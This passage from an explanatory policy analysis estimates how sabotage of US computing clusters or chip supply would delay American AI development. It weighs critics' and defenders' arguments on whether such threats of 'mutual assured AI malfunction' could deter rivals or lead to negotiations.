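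In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of the computing used for research, so four times as much computing doubles the speed. Losing 90% of research computing would then leave research speed at about 32% of its earlier level ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$), while losing 3% would reduce it by only 1.5%. If speed instead rose in direct proportion to computing, the 90% loss would leave 10% of the earlier speed. The square root is an assumption, and nobody has measured the relationship for a laboratory that has suddenly lost most of its machines.

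Delayed projects can also catch up. In Gan's scenario, where computing doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing, instead of half, to follow its old schedule. If it still used half, it would have four times the research computing that schedule required and would initially work twice as fast. This result applies to a laboratory that paused with its fleet intact, so it fits the loss of one cluster better than the loss of most of a country's computing.

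The simulation's three-year limit depends on the even stronger assumption that AI systems will speed up AI research enough for better algorithms to eventually make up for the missing hardware. If that speedup were weak, a long loss of chip production could delay a country by more than three years. However, rivals would then have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough.

### Whether such delays deter

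Delaney's threshold of a six-month delay to American AI development applies to a whole campaign, including missile strikes, cyberattacks and other sabotage.

| Loss to the United States | Estimated national delay | Meets the six-month threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt cluster | Days, or a few months if it held the leading project | Probably not |
| 90% of installed computing, while construction continues | Up to about 5 months | Narrowly misses it |
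| The same, with a two-month halt in construction | Up to about 7 months | Yes |
| Most of the chip supply | Up to several years | Yes, unless one project gets most of the existing computing |

The delay in the second row is too close to six months to tell whether the real delay would be shorter or longer than that. It would reach six months if the doubling time were just over ten months instead of 8.7. Slower software research would also lengthen the delay, while giving the surviving machines to one project would shorten it.

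Six months may also be too short to change which country leads. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would still need about a year to catch up, because it has to make the same progress with less computing power. On that estimate, a six-month delay would narrow the American lead but not end it.

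Critics doubt that MAIM's threats of sabotage would work even if attacks caused long delays. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that some advances do not depend on large clusters, so destroying clusters would not stop them. It also warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

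A rival might also have less to fear from losing the race than MAIM assumes. CNAS (2026), an American security policy think tank, argues that a country with human-level AI would not automatically dominate others. It would first have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might be difficult or too expensive. A government that expected to have time to respond would be less willing to risk a war for a six-month delay.

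MAIM's defenders reply that a short delay can matter a lot at the right moment. Commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, they argued that the danger comes from the gap in capability, and that a few months' lead could become a very large gap if AI systems took over AI research. They expected this to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, so a six-month delay would equal a third of that period.

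The defenders also answer the objection that training can move elsewhere. They say states could agree to keep their computing concentrated and open to disruption, because each would benefit from being able to stop the other. Such an agreement would be hard to reach because it would limit the reserves and second sites that shorten an owner's recovery, and governments would have to accept recovering more slowly from accidents and from attacks by anyone outside the agreement.

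Another defence is that the threat only has to get governments to negotiate. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states could use their ability to sabotage AI projects as leverage to demand transparency. An October 2026 article in AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, presented deterrence as a starting point for cooperation between the United States and China. A year's delay might be enough for this, if the two governments could agree on inspections in that time. Delaney considers reliable verification essential, because otherwise each side would be tempted to break the agreement first.

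The simulation's author doubts that time gained by bombing would be used so well. An attacked country would probably move its work into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on overtaking its attacker. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory could halve the risk from a given model in 2.9 months by devoting all its computing to safety, but a strike would destroy much of that computing. The author still thinks cyberattacks or economic sanctions might deter states with less risk of war, although nobody has yet estimated how much delay these would cause.
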